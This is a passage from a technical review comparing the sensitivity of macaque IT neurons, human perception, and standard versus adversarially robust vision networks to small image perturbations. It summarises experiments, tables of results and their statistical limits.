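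| Target site | Average increase (standard deviations) | Range over clean photographs (spikes per second) | Average response to perturbed photographs (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 54–294 | 514 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 78–223 | 252 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 27–164 | 152 |

At the first two sites, the average response to the perturbed photographs was stronger than the response to any of the 50 clean ones. Responses at non-target sites mostly stayed close to normal.

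In four of the experiments, Gaziv and colleagues tried to raise activity in a chosen combination of ten sites. The typical increase was 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times the size of the unintended changes. The unintended changes pointed in different directions for different photographs, so they partly cancelled when averaged over photographs, and the ratio rose to 4.9. Attempts to lower activity seemed to work less well in preliminary tests, and the researchers did not pursue them.

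The perturbation had to be tailored to each photograph. When Gaziv and colleagues searched the model for one fixed pattern that would raise a target's response in any photograph, the predicted effect fell to about zero. The gradient of a deep network unit likewise differs from one photograph to the next. The method also worked under more natural viewing conditions. With sequences of crops from a single scene, each shown for about 180 milliseconds to imitate eye movements, the typical increase was 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 under the usual laboratory conditions.

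These increases are larger than the ones Guo and colleagues found, but Gaziv and colleagues penalised changes to the other sites and did not limit the size of the perturbation, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared at a given ε. They call the patterns nearly imperceptible based on visual inspection, not a detection test. Their experiments confirm, in more animals, that subtle changes to a photograph can strongly affect the responses of IT sites. The experiments do not replicate the finding that IT is as sensitive as a robust network at a given ε, and no independent laboratory appears to have done so either.

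### How firm is the comparison?

Twenty-one sites is a small sample of IT, which has about ten million neurons by Gaziv and colleagues' estimate. Experimenters also tend to keep the sites that respond reliably to images, which may not be typical. With so few sites, "slightly less than IT" is best taken to mean that IT sites and robust units are about equally sensitive.

#### Several neurons on one electrode

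Most sites combine several neurons, and the effect of this on normalised sensitivity is less obvious than it looks. Suppose a site adds up k neurons whose responses have equal spread and whose gradients have equal length. Let ρ be the average correlation between two neurons' responses over photographs, and γ the average cosine of the angle between their gradients. Then

(sensitivity of the sum) / (sensitivity of one neuron) = √[ (1 + (k − 1)γ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ]

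If ρ and γ are equal, the site is exactly as sensitive as its neurons. But neighbouring IT neurons often prefer similar things, so their responses to photographs rise and fall together, even though the faint patterns that affect them most may differ. With five neurons, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0, the ratio is 0.58, so the recording would underestimate a typical neuron's sensitivity by over 40%. This underestimate doesn't arise for a network unit unless the experimenter averages units in the same way before attacking them.

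#### Unequal knowledge

The most serious problem is that the experimenters had exact gradients only for the networks. This, like the mixing of neurons, probably makes IT look more stable than it is, so the two halves of the result are not equally certain.

The finding that IT sites are at least about as sensitive as robust units is secure, because a better model of the monkey could only raise the figure for IT. The tenfold gap between IT sites and standard units is less secure. It would disappear if the perturbations shown to the monkey had a cosine of only 0.1 with the true gradients. That cosine is still about 39 times that of a random pattern, so a model could be a very useful guide and still miss nine-tenths of a site's sensitivity.

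Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how an encoding model can predict responses well and still be far off about how to change them. The model predicts a response by computing w·x, where w is the list of fitted weights and x the image's features. Photographs vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, notably the ones that carry high spatial frequencies. An error in the weights for a direction in which photographs hardly vary barely affects the predictions, so the regression does little to correct it. But a search for the best perturbation moves the image along w itself, following every weight in proportion to its size, including any error in it.

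Suppose a site responds to a single feature, with a weight of 1, and that feature has a standard deviation of 5 over photographs. The images also contain 100 other features, with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, that don't affect the site. If the fitted model wrongly has a weight of 1 for each of these too, its predictions still correlate with the true responses at 0.995. But the fitted weights have a length of √101, or about 10, of which only 1 lies in the right direction. Their cosine with the true weights is therefore about 0.1, and a perturbation computed from the model moves the site only about a tenth as far as the best perturbation of the same size.

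A simulation by Gaziv and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the monkey with units sampled from the network their model was based on, so only the fitted map could introduce error. Even with as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended changes was one fifth of what the model predicted. The model also overestimated the effects in real monkeys, although it mostly predicted correctly which combinations of sites would be easiest to move.

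#### A robust network as the guide

Guo and colleagues based their encoding model on a robust network, and later work supports that choice. Prince, Wang and colleagues (*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, 2025) fitted two encoding models to face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys, one built on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on a robust version. The two models predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. They then used each model to alter ten photographs in eleven graded steps, from images that should suppress a site to images that should excite it. The table shows the average correlation between intended and measured responses at the five most reliable sites in each monkey.

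| Guide | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, summarises a larger project with five macaques and ten networks, in which adversarially trained networks were again the ones that consistently steered neurons as intended. These studies come from a different laboratory and did not limit the changes to a small ε, so they support the method rather than the measured sensitivity.

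Using a robust network to find perturbations that change IT responses can bias the results, even when the perturbations are effective. They follow patterns to which robust networks respond. An IT site might also be sensitive to patterns that have little effect on a robust network after training, and the search would miss these. The close match between IT and robust networks may therefore partly result from the search method.

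The encoding model's sensitivity doesn't help settle this. McNeal and Ratan Murty applied a measure like that of Guo and colleagues to models of human brain scans, but did not test any brains. They built the models on 14 pretrained networks and on robust versions of ResNet-50, to predict activity in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Prediction accuracy hardly differed between models, but small perturbations caused large changes in the predictions of those built on standard networks and much smaller changes in those built on robust networks. The encoding models had inherited their sensitivity from the underlying networks.

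McNeal and Ratan Murty consider the steadier models closer to the brain, partly because they think a change that people cannot see should not alter a model's predictions of their brain responses. The monkey recordings make that premise doubtful, because IT sites did respond to subtle changes, and how much they respond is the question at issue.

#### Dividing by the spread

The tenfold gap also depends on how the change in response is measured. A neuron's firing rate has an upper limit, but a ResNet-50 unit's activation does not. If a site's response to photographs averages 150 spikes per second with a standard deviation of 50, an increase of ten standard deviations would raise it to 650. Few sites could fire that fast, even if they were very sensitive to faint patterns. Some of the gap at large ε may therefore reflect this limit, and comparing slopes at small ε would be fairer.

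The category test largely avoids this difficulty because its standard of comparison is instead the site's response to its own preferred objects. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog interpret the results as showing that, by this standard, IT sites may need even smaller perturbations than the units of robust networks. Since both standards place IT near the robust networks, the match is unlikely to come from the normalisation alone.

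### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

People and monkeys seem to recognise objects reliably despite small changes to an image, but Guo and colleagues found that the IT neurons recognition depends on are sensitive to such changes. They consider two explanations. Perception may be less stable than it seems, with weak points that went unnoticed because nobody had a good enough way to search for them. Alternatively, the brain may read IT activity in a way that makes recognition more stable than the responses of individual neurons.

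Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox to explain. They praise the experiment but reject an assumption they see in its interpretation, that IT uses a sparse code in which a few neurons represent each category. One neuron in the experiment normally fired most for pressure gauges, but after a slight perturbation it fired most for pictures of dogs. If the monkey recognized objects using only a handful of such neurons, it should have seen a gauge in those pictures. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that it still saw a dog. In that case, either IT does not represent categories at all, which decades of recordings contradict, or it represents each category across many neurons.

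One step in their argument is untested, because the monkey only had to keep its gaze still and no one knows how it would have categorized the picture. If its perception did change, the first of Guo and colleagues' explanations would be right, and that would resolve the puzzle in a different way.

However, there is independent evidence for a widely spread code. Majaj and colleagues found that weighted sums of IT firing rates reproduced the human pattern of easy and hard recognition tests. Extrapolating from their recordings, they estimated that such a sum would need about 60,000 neurons to account for human performance. Restricting the sums to follow the known face-selective patches of IT did not improve the predictions. A single neuron has little effect on a sum that large. If the neurons' responses had an average correlation of 0.05, a perturbation that moved one neuron by five standard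 deviations would shift the sum by less than a thousandth of its own standard deviation.

Lonnqvist and colleagues also claim more generally that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. The formula for several neurons on one electrode shows why when applied to all the responses that a later brain area adds up. The correlations and cosines then refer to responses after reversing the sign of any neuron that counts against the category.

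| Neurons in the sum | Correlation over photographs (ρ) | Alignment of gradients (γ) | Sensitivity of the sum relative to one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 60,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 60,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.99 | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, the decision combines sensitive neurons and is about 55 times as stable as any of them. In the last row, the decision depends on the small difference between two neurons that respond almost identically to photographs, and it is ten times as fragile as either. The sensitivity of single neurons is therefore weak evidence about perception on its own.

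The middle rows show how much the protection depends on γ. An average alignment of just 0.01 between the neurons' gradients, too small to notice in any one pair, removes most of it. A large population doesn't guarantee stability, because an adversary who targets the sum can push 60,000 neurons slightly in a coordinated way. The decision is protected when the neurons' responses are more aligned for photographs than for perturbations. Neither Guo and colleagues nor their critics measured whether this is true of IT.

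The closest evidence comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who moved one site without much effect on its neighbours. This shows that the gradients of different sites are at least partly separate. But they designed the search to find patterns with few side effects, so the results are weak evidence about how well the gradients align on average. They also recorded only about ten sites, so the response of the rest of IT is unknown. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many states of IT may correspond to nearly the same percept, which would let a perturbation move neurons a long way without changing what the animal sees. They leave testing this idea to future work.

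The objection of Lonnqvist and colleagues does not undermine the comparison between units and neurons. A network's classifier also takes a weighted sum over many units (2,048 in ResNet-50), so Guo and colleagues were comparing one component of a distributed code with another. But the objection does mean that even if IT neurons are about as sensitive as robust units, we cannot infer that primate vision is about as fragile as a robust network. Lonnqvist and colleagues also argue that recordings from a small group of neurons may miss much of the code, so researchers should give more weight to behavioural tests and larger recordings when they score networks as models of the brain.

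The brain does not average away every local disturbance, which limits the population argument. Monkeys can learn to report optogenetic stimulation of a small part of IT, where experimenters use light to activate neurons they have made sensitive to it. In *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* (2026), stimulation raised IT firing by similar amounts with and without a picture on the screen. An analysis of detectability gave a true positive rate of 92% with a picture and 74% without one, which suggests that an added signal in IT must cross some threshold at a later stage of processing before the animal notices it. However, light drives a whole patch of neighbouring neurons at once, while a perturbation computed for one site may leave most of the patch unaffected.

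## Do IT neurons respond to the same perturbations as standard network units?

An IT site and a network unit can be equally sensitive to small perturbations and still respond to different ones. Guo and colleagues measured how much a site's response changes under perturbations designed for that site. If IT neurons relied on the same non-robust features as standard networks, a perturbation designed for a standard network should change their responses too.

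An IT site that hardly responds to a network unit's perturbation may be insensitive in general, or it may be sensitive to other patterns. The effect of a small perturbation depends on the site's overall sensitivity and on the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the site's gradient. For example, a perturbation might move a standard unit by ten standard deviations, while the site's own best perturbation of that size moves the site by one. The unit's perturbation would also move the site by one standard deviation if the two gradients coincide, by 0.1 if their cosine is 0.1, and by about 0.003 if they are unrelated. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by dividing the site's response to the unit's perturbation by its response to the best perturbation known for that site. No published experiment seems to report this ratio for single units of a standard network, so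 the evidence about whether units and sites are sensitive to the same patterns is indirect.

### Perturbations aimed at network layers

Experimenters usually test a network's directions on a brain by building an encoding model from the network. If the resulting perturbation fails, the cause may be the network's features or the fitted weights. Guo and colleagues ran one test without fitted weights while choosing a model for their main experiment. They computed perturbations aimed at layers of ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different values of ε, then measured how well these perturbations transferred to IT. Perturbations aimed at the first block of the last stage of a network trained with ε = 2 transferred best.

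The same layer of the same network ranked first in two tests on ordinary photographs, which used separate recordings of responses to 12,000 images. One measured whether images that produce similar activity in the layer also produce similar activity in IT, and the other measured how well a weighted sum of the layer's units predicts IT activity. Guo and colleagues found that the perturbation test seemed to separate the candidates more sharply than either of these tests. They also found that the layer most similar to IT was deeper in networks trained with a larger ε.

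The test suggests that the amount of adversarial training affects which directions a network shares with IT. But it only ranks the candidate networks, and even the best one matched IT's directions imperfectly. In the main experiment, perturbations of ε = 1 changed the sites' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second, although the model had already learned from about 20,000 samples by the second day. If the sites' sensitivity stayed the same, the second-day perturbations had an average cosine of at most 0.37 (1/2.7) with the sites' true gradients. The model therefore had to learn much of IT's preferred direction from the recordings.

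That direction is not simply towards the objects a site prefers. When Guo and colleagues blended a photograph with one from another class, the sites responded less than they did to the model's perturbations. The images that produced the strongest responses at ε = 10 usually didn't look like the sites' preferred categories either.

### Images made to deceive classifiers

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tested images made with standard networks on neurons in the face patches, which are clusters of IT neurons that respond strongly to faces. They tried to turn human faces into monkey faces, monkey faces into human faces, and random noise into human faces. Their main methods were:

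- blending the picture with the closest of 250 pictures from the target category, in some cases after shifting, rotating or scaling that picture to fit;
- blending it with a version made by CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of picture into another;
- a gradient search that raised the target category's score in 14 standard classifiers at once;
- a gradient search on an encoding model, made from a standard ResNet-101 and fitted to 22 face-patch neurons in one monkey.

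The changes were far larger than those in the experiments on small perturbations. Their mean squared size ranged from 200 to 800, a root-mean-square change of 14 to 28 grey levels per pixel. Yuan and colleagues convert this to an L2 length of about 12 to 25 by counting one channel per pixel. Counting three colour channels, as elsewhere in this comparison, gives 21 to 43.

The two monkeys held their gaze on the screen and made no choices. Yuan and colleagues trained statistical classifiers to tell human from monkey faces using the recorded neural responses. The classifiers were about 98% accurate on unaltered faces. An altered image counted as a success when these classifiers assigned it to the target category. The table gives success rates at the largest size.

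| Method | Human face to monkey face | Noise to human face |
|---|---|---|
| Blend with CycleGAN version | 21% | 76% |
| Search on the encoding model for the target's response pattern | 19% | 81% |
| Blend with fitted picture | 16% | 91% |
| Simple blend | 10% | 87% |
| Search on 14 classifiers | No effect found | 0.6% |
| Most successful control images | 16% | 16% |

Yuan and colleagues could not interpret the results for the third direction, monkey to human, because even blurring and other general damage made the neural classifiers output "human".

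The 0.6% is weak evidence that IT ignores what deceives classifiers, because these images did not deceive the classifiers either. Making the networks classify noise as a human face would have required a mean squared change of about 5,300, well above the search's limit of 800. The change from human to monkey faces is more informative, because it reached 50% success on the networks at a mean squared change of only 2.1, an L2 length of about 2.2. Perturbations nearly 20 times as long had no apparent effect on how the neurons represented the faces.

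This result has limits. The best method succeeded only 21% of the time, and one set of controls, the CycleGAN changes turned upside down, reached 16%, so the neurons' responses were hard to shift towards "monkey" with any of the methods tested. The success rate also measures only changes between the two face categories, so it would miss a neuron that changed in some other way. The search penalised rough patterns and shifted the image at random on each step. Both suppress high frequencies, so the changes it produced were smoother than ordinary adversarial perturbations.

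Online volunteers, unlike the monkeys, sorted the pictures themselves, with no time limit. At the largest size, they labeled as "monkey" 64% of the human faces altered with the encoding model, compared with 14% for the best control. Images made with the classifiers were generally ineffective on people too. Images that succeeded with people also tended to succeed in the monkey recordings, and the correlation was about as high as the consistency of the data allowed.

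The human-to-monkey images made with the encoding model also deceived the classifiers, with success rates of 80% to 100% even at the smallest perturbation size tested. Images designed through neural responses therefore worked on both networks and people, while images designed through classifiers worked only on networks. The encoding model contained one of the 14 classifiers, which may partly explain this difference. Even so, a standard network evidently has some features that can help change what people see, at least when the changes to the image are large.

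Yuan and colleagues estimate that the networks' thresholds, measured in squared differences, were more than 100 times lower than those of primates. In terms of length, the gap is about 11-fold for turning monkey faces into human ones and 19-fold for the reverse. They add that the gap probably overstates the difference in robustness, because they could search the networks much more effectively than the brain.

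### Steering IT with standard and robust networks

Yuan and colleagues had no robust network to compare with their standard ones. Prince and colleagues made that comparison. In both of their monkeys, the responses of IT sites followed the intended steps much more closely when the guiding network was robust.

The correlation measures how regularly the responses followed the steps, not how much they changed. If the scatter around the steps was equal for both guides, the size of the effect is proportional to r/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. This gives relative effects of about 1.7 for the robust guide and 0.5 for the standard guide in the first monkey, and 1.0 and 0.3 in the second. On this rough estimate, the standard guide had about a third of the robust guide's effect in each animal, which makes its directions poor but still much better than random.

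Some of the difference could come from the size of the changes. Each model altered the photographs to reach set levels of its own predicted response. A standard model's predictions shift more for the same change in pixels, so it may have made smaller changes. Prince and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by making images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression, so both predictions concerned the same picture. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

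*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, when the models guided changes to images, the robust model strengthened connected contours, such as the curves of a face, while the standard model mostly altered textures such as fur. Fur is a visible part of the pictured animal, so the standard model's failure does not mean that it relied on imperceptible patterns.

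The larger project that Wang summarised also included neurons in the earlier visual areas V3 and V4. The models that guided it reliably included an adversarially trained vision transformer, so the advantage is not limited to convolutional networks.

Wang and colleagues also report that networks that steered the neurons badly tended to add high spatial frequencies, which had less effect on the neurons. Yet some of these networks could still predict which images made by other networks would work.

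Their regression theory explains how a model can accurately predict responses to other models' perturbations but not to its own. In the earlier example, the fitted model wrongly gave 100 irrelevant features the same weight of 1 as the one feature that drives the site. If a better model is used to design a perturbation of length 3 that changes only the true feature, the faulty model correctly predicts that the response will rise by 3. A perturbation of the same length designed with the faulty model spreads the change over all 101 features. The faulty model predicts that this will raise the response by 30, but the response rises by only 0.3.

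So poor steering by a standard encoding model may be partly due to the regression. The model also combines many units, and the blend can behave quite differently from the individual units. Suppose that each standard unit's gradient has a visible part of length 1, which it shares with an IT site's gradient, and a faint part of length 10, which is different for every unit. The cosine between each unit's gradient and the site's gradient is then only 0.1. In an average of 100 such units, the faint parts largely cancel, leaving a length of 1, and the cosine rises to 0.71. An ideal blend could therefore steer the site well even if its individual units could not. Fitting the regression to photographs does little to favor this blend, because the faint parts hardly affect the predictions for those images.

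Gaziv and colleagues used only a robust guide, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a standard network would have done worse. But they could change the activity of one site without much effect on the others, so IT has no single preferred direction. A network unit could therefore share a direction with one site but not with its neighbours. They also perturbed sequences of scene crops in 11 ways to raise activity at chosen combinations of six sites. When they plotted the average changes side by side, the pattern spelled a recognisable "MIT".

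Gaziv and colleagues' typical increase of 2.7 standard deviations for combinations of ten sites may be somewhat high, because in three of the four experiments behind it, eight of the ten combinations were the ones the model predicted would be easiest to raise. They sampled evenly from easy and hard combinations only in the fourth experiment.

### Perturbations of models fitted to human brain scans

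McNeal and Ratan Murty also asked whether their encoding models of human brain regions, 14 of them built on standard networks, share directions with one another. The models predict data from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The scans came from four people who viewed 1,000 photographs. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone viewing a perturbed image, so every effect they report is a change in a model's prediction.

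Each perturbation was a single gradient step of length 5, taken to change the average prediction for 50 reliable voxels in a given person and region. Perturbations from one standard model strongly affected that model but had little effect on other standard models or on robust ones. Perturbations from robust models transferred better, although they still affected other models less than the one they came from.

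These transfer results depend on both the amount and the direction of a model's sensitivity, since a robust model's predictions change little under most small perturbations. In a second analysis, which dealt with direction alone, McNeal and Ratan Murty computed the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of the 50 voxel predictions changes with each pixel value. They extracted from it 50 perpendicular pixel patterns that span all the directions to which the predictions are locally sensitive. They compared these sets between models on scales from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

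Standard models overlapped little with one another, and the cosines between their leading patterns were near zero. Robust models overlapped more with one another but only modestly with standard ones. Some of this difference may be due to architecture, because the robust models were all ResNet-50s, while the standard ones included several kinds of convolutional network, vision transformers and vision-language models.

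The low overlap between the 14 models' directions limits how closely they can match the brain as a group, and no brain scan is needed to show this. If the 14 directions were exactly perpendicular, their squared cosines with any other direction would add up to at most 1. Their root-mean-square cosine with the direction that most affects a real brain region could then be no more than 1/√14, or about 0.27. One model might match the brain closely, but most of them could not. The limit of 0.27 is approximate because the real directions are only approximately perpendicular.

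McNeal and Ratan Murty also increased the perturbation until it changed each model's own prediction by a fixed amount. Robust models needed much larger perturbations, which now transferred reliably to other models and changed the images in ways people could interpret. Perturbations aimed at the face region made images look either more or less face-like, and those meant to raise the scene region's response turned people into parts of the background. Random noise of the same size had less effect on the models, so size alone doesn't explain the transfer. However, visible edits chosen without any brain model would have been a stronger control than random noise.

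It is less clear whether robust models predict brain responses as well as standard ones. McNeal and Ratan Murty found similar accuracy, but *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI* reports that adversarial training made encoding models more robust but less accurate. A model can therefore be somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs and still be a better match for the directions of image change to which neurons are sensitive.

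Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, made the kind of brain recordings that McNeal and Ratan Murty's work lacks, but for hearing. They synthesised sounds for which a standard and a robust model made different predictions, and measured the responses of human auditory cortex with functional MRI. The robust model predicted these responses much better in every region tested, a difference that did not appear with natural sounds. This agrees with the results from IT, but the study tested hearing rather than vision, and its sounds were not small perturbations of natural ones.

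### Which changes were visible?

The account of non-robust features concerns patterns that people do not notice, and only some of these experiments used such patterns.

| Work | Network behind the perturbation | L2 size | Could people see the change? | Measured responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Robust | 1 | No, in a detection test | IT sites |
| Guo and colleagues | Robust | 2.5 to 10 | Not established | IT sites |
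| Gaziv and colleagues | Robust | No fixed limit | Barely, by inspection | IT sites |
| Yuan and colleagues | Standard | 21 to 43 | Yes, at least at the larger sizes | IT neurons, human choices |
| Prince and colleagues | Standard and robust | No stated limit | Yes, as changes in contour or texture | IT sites |
| McNeal and Ratan Murty, transfer test | Standard and robust | 5 | No, in pilot data | None |
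| McNeal and Ratan Murty, fixed effect | Robust | Larger, as needed | Yes | None |

Yuan and colleagues call their smallest changes barely perceptible, while Guo and colleagues describe the whole range as clearly visible.

The invisible perturbations shown to a monkey came from robust networks. The results show that IT sites respond to some patterns people miss, but not that the same patterns affect standard units. The tests that used a standard network's directions in IT relied on changes that were mostly visible. They support the conclusion that IT and standard networks differ in which patterns affect them, but extending this to invisible patterns is an extrapolation. It is reasonable because a pattern that barely changes a neuron's response at a length of 43 is unlikely to change it much at a length of 2. But a search limited to small perturbations may find a different pattern than a search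 that allows larger ones.

The layer test by Guo and colleagues comes closest to filling the gap because it involved no fitted weights, though it compared whole layers rather than individual units. A direct experiment would compute perturbations of ε = 1 to 3 for single standard units and show them to a monkey along with the best perturbations known for each site. If a unit's perturbation raises a site's response by 0.1 standard deviations on average, and the response to a single image varies by one standard deviation between showings, then showing the clean and perturbed versions of 100 photographs eight times each would reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect. This looks feasible, since it would take 1,600 presentations and Gaziv and colleagues made more than 20,000 in a single session.

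## Do the perturbations shift human judgments?

The monkeys in the IT experiments only had to hold their gaze still, so the recordings do not show whether a perturbation changed what the animals saw. People can report what they see, and since 2018 experimenters have asked them to name briefly flashed pictures, guess a network's answer, and choose between two versions of one photograph. Perturbations made with standard networks bias these choices slightly. Perturbations made with robust networks can change which object people report, though the clearest effects come from perturbations large enough to see.

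For experiments that used an L-infinity limit, the L2 sizes given are upper bounds for images rescaled to 224 by 224 pixels.

### Brief glimpses of large perturbations

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, then covered each picture with flickering noise for a fifth of a second. The viewers pressed one of two buttons to say whether they had seen a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered photographs, which makes a small additional effect from the perturbations easier to measure.

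The experimenters computed each perturbation on ten standard convolutional networks at once, with a limit of 32 grey levels (at most ε = 49). They placed a simulated retina in front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture as the eye does. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which preserved its strength and texture but destroyed its alignment with the photograph. The upside-down version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while upright perturbations fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

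People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues republished these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) and estimated the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), or 0.66 standard deviations.

In other trials, neither choice was correct. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with only "cat" and "dog" as choices. The perturbation limit was 40 grey levels (at most ε = 61). For all three pairs of categories, people chose the targeted answer more than half the time, so the perturbations did not only make the pictures harder to recognise but also shifted people's choices towards the target.

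The main objection is that perturbations this large can alter visible content. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made them noticeable, and judged only that they were too small to change how someone with unlimited time would categorize the image. The control, which turns the perturbation upside down, doesn't fully answer the objection, because an upright perturbation can fall across the ears or muzzle that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one falls elsewhere.

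To test whether the perturbations hid detail in the images, Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 online participants unlimited time to sort cats from dogs. The error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones, so hidden detail may explain part of the original effect. It cannot explain the aeroplane trials, where the images contained no cat or dog, but a perturbation of 40 grey levels could have created faintly dog-like shapes. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations broke up some edges, strengthened others and changed textures.

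### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to "think like a machine" and guess which label a network had given to a strange picture. They ran eight experiments online, with about 200 people in each of the first seven and 400 in the last. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The controls were wrong labels rather than control images.

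The pictures came from published attacks on networks. Some were patterns or television static generated from scratch, so there was no original photograph against which to measure a perturbation. Others were handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with odd surface textures. None was a photograph with a faint change spread across it.

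Zhou and Firestone reported the percentage of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data to calculate how often the average person agreed with the network.

| Pictures and choice | People analysed | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
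| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but asked "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static, eight pictures | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine choices | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a corner patch | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
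| Rendered objects | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many labels. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who matched the network at least twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. By this rule, 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half or more of the pictures.

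Average agreement was still above chance, so Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments to find out why. In one, 200 people labelled ten of the patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the wrong labels shared an obvious visual feature with the pattern (a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano could equally suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp). People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unsuitable labels.

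Agreement also depended on the picture. People agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns that other volunteers had judged most like their category, and below chance on those judged least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. In a further test, people's agreement was slightly below chance when the wrong labels were well chosen, even though at least nine out of ten networks gave each picture the same label.

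The most relevant of the five experiments used images of static that the experimenters made with two standard networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18. People saw three of these images and picked the one that matched a given category. They performed at chance overall and did not do reliably better on any single image. The networks evidently responded to information in the static that people could not use. But static has high contrast at every spatial frequency, so it may mask a pattern that people could detect on a smoother background.

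Zhou and Firestone doubted that their finding would extend to faint patterns. One well-known perturbation makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, and they did not expect people to see a gibbon in it, even with only two labels to choose from.

### Choosing between two nearly identical photographs

Veerabadran and colleagues designed a task that could detect much weaker effects. Participants viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Since both versions came from the same photograph, its original content could not favour either answer.

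The experimenters made the perturbations by attacking six standard networks together. They limited the change to each pixel value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels, which allows L2 sizes of up to 3, 6, 12 and 24 respectively. They used three kinds of pair in the task.

| Photograph | One version | Other version | People | Average bias above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | More cat-like to the networks | Less cat-like to the networks | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
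| Not a cat | Perturbed towards "cat" | The same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Neither a cat nor a truck | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

"Cat" and "truck" stand for several categories, including dogs, birds, bottles and clocks. The bias went in the predicted direction for every category tested and grew with the size of the perturbation. Even at 2 grey levels, it was between 0.18 and 0.20 standard deviations in each of the three experiments.

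In the cat-or-truck design, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials at that size, while a network not used to compute the perturbations made it on 85.3%. Each person completed 96 scored trials, or 24 at each size if the sizes were equally common. A person who guessed on 24 trials would typically miss 50% by about 10 percentage points, so a 2-point bias can't be detected in one person. Averaging over 389 people shrinks that error to about half a point. The finding is therefore statistically solid, although the effect is only about half an extra predicted choice per person in 24 trials.

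#### Controls against simple artefacts

Each type of pair rules out some trivial explanations but not others. A perturbation that makes a cat more cat-like to networks might only sharpen the picture, while its counterpart blurs it. Mirroring the perturbation preserves its sharpness and strength, but people found the unmirrored version more distorted and might have chosen it for that reason. In a follow-up experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people's choices did not depend on how distorted the pictures looked.

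The cat-or-truck pairs provide the best control because people answered both questions about the same two images. Their answers changed with the question, whereas someone who preferred the sharper, brighter or stranger picture would have picked it whichever question they were asked. However, the question may seem absurd, for example when neither of two omelettes looks anything like a cat.

Further checks found no sign that the effect came from a few unusual images or depended on conspicuous perturbations, such as texture painted onto a clear sky. Images that produced a larger bias in a network not used for the search also tended to produce a larger bias in people, but the rank correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29.

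#### Were the changes visible?

A limit of 2 grey levels allows perturbations with up to three times the norm of those that people failed to detect in the test by Guo and colleagues. Comparing two versions side by side without a time limit should also make differences easier to find. The smallest perturbations were probably close to the threshold of visibility, and the largest well above it.

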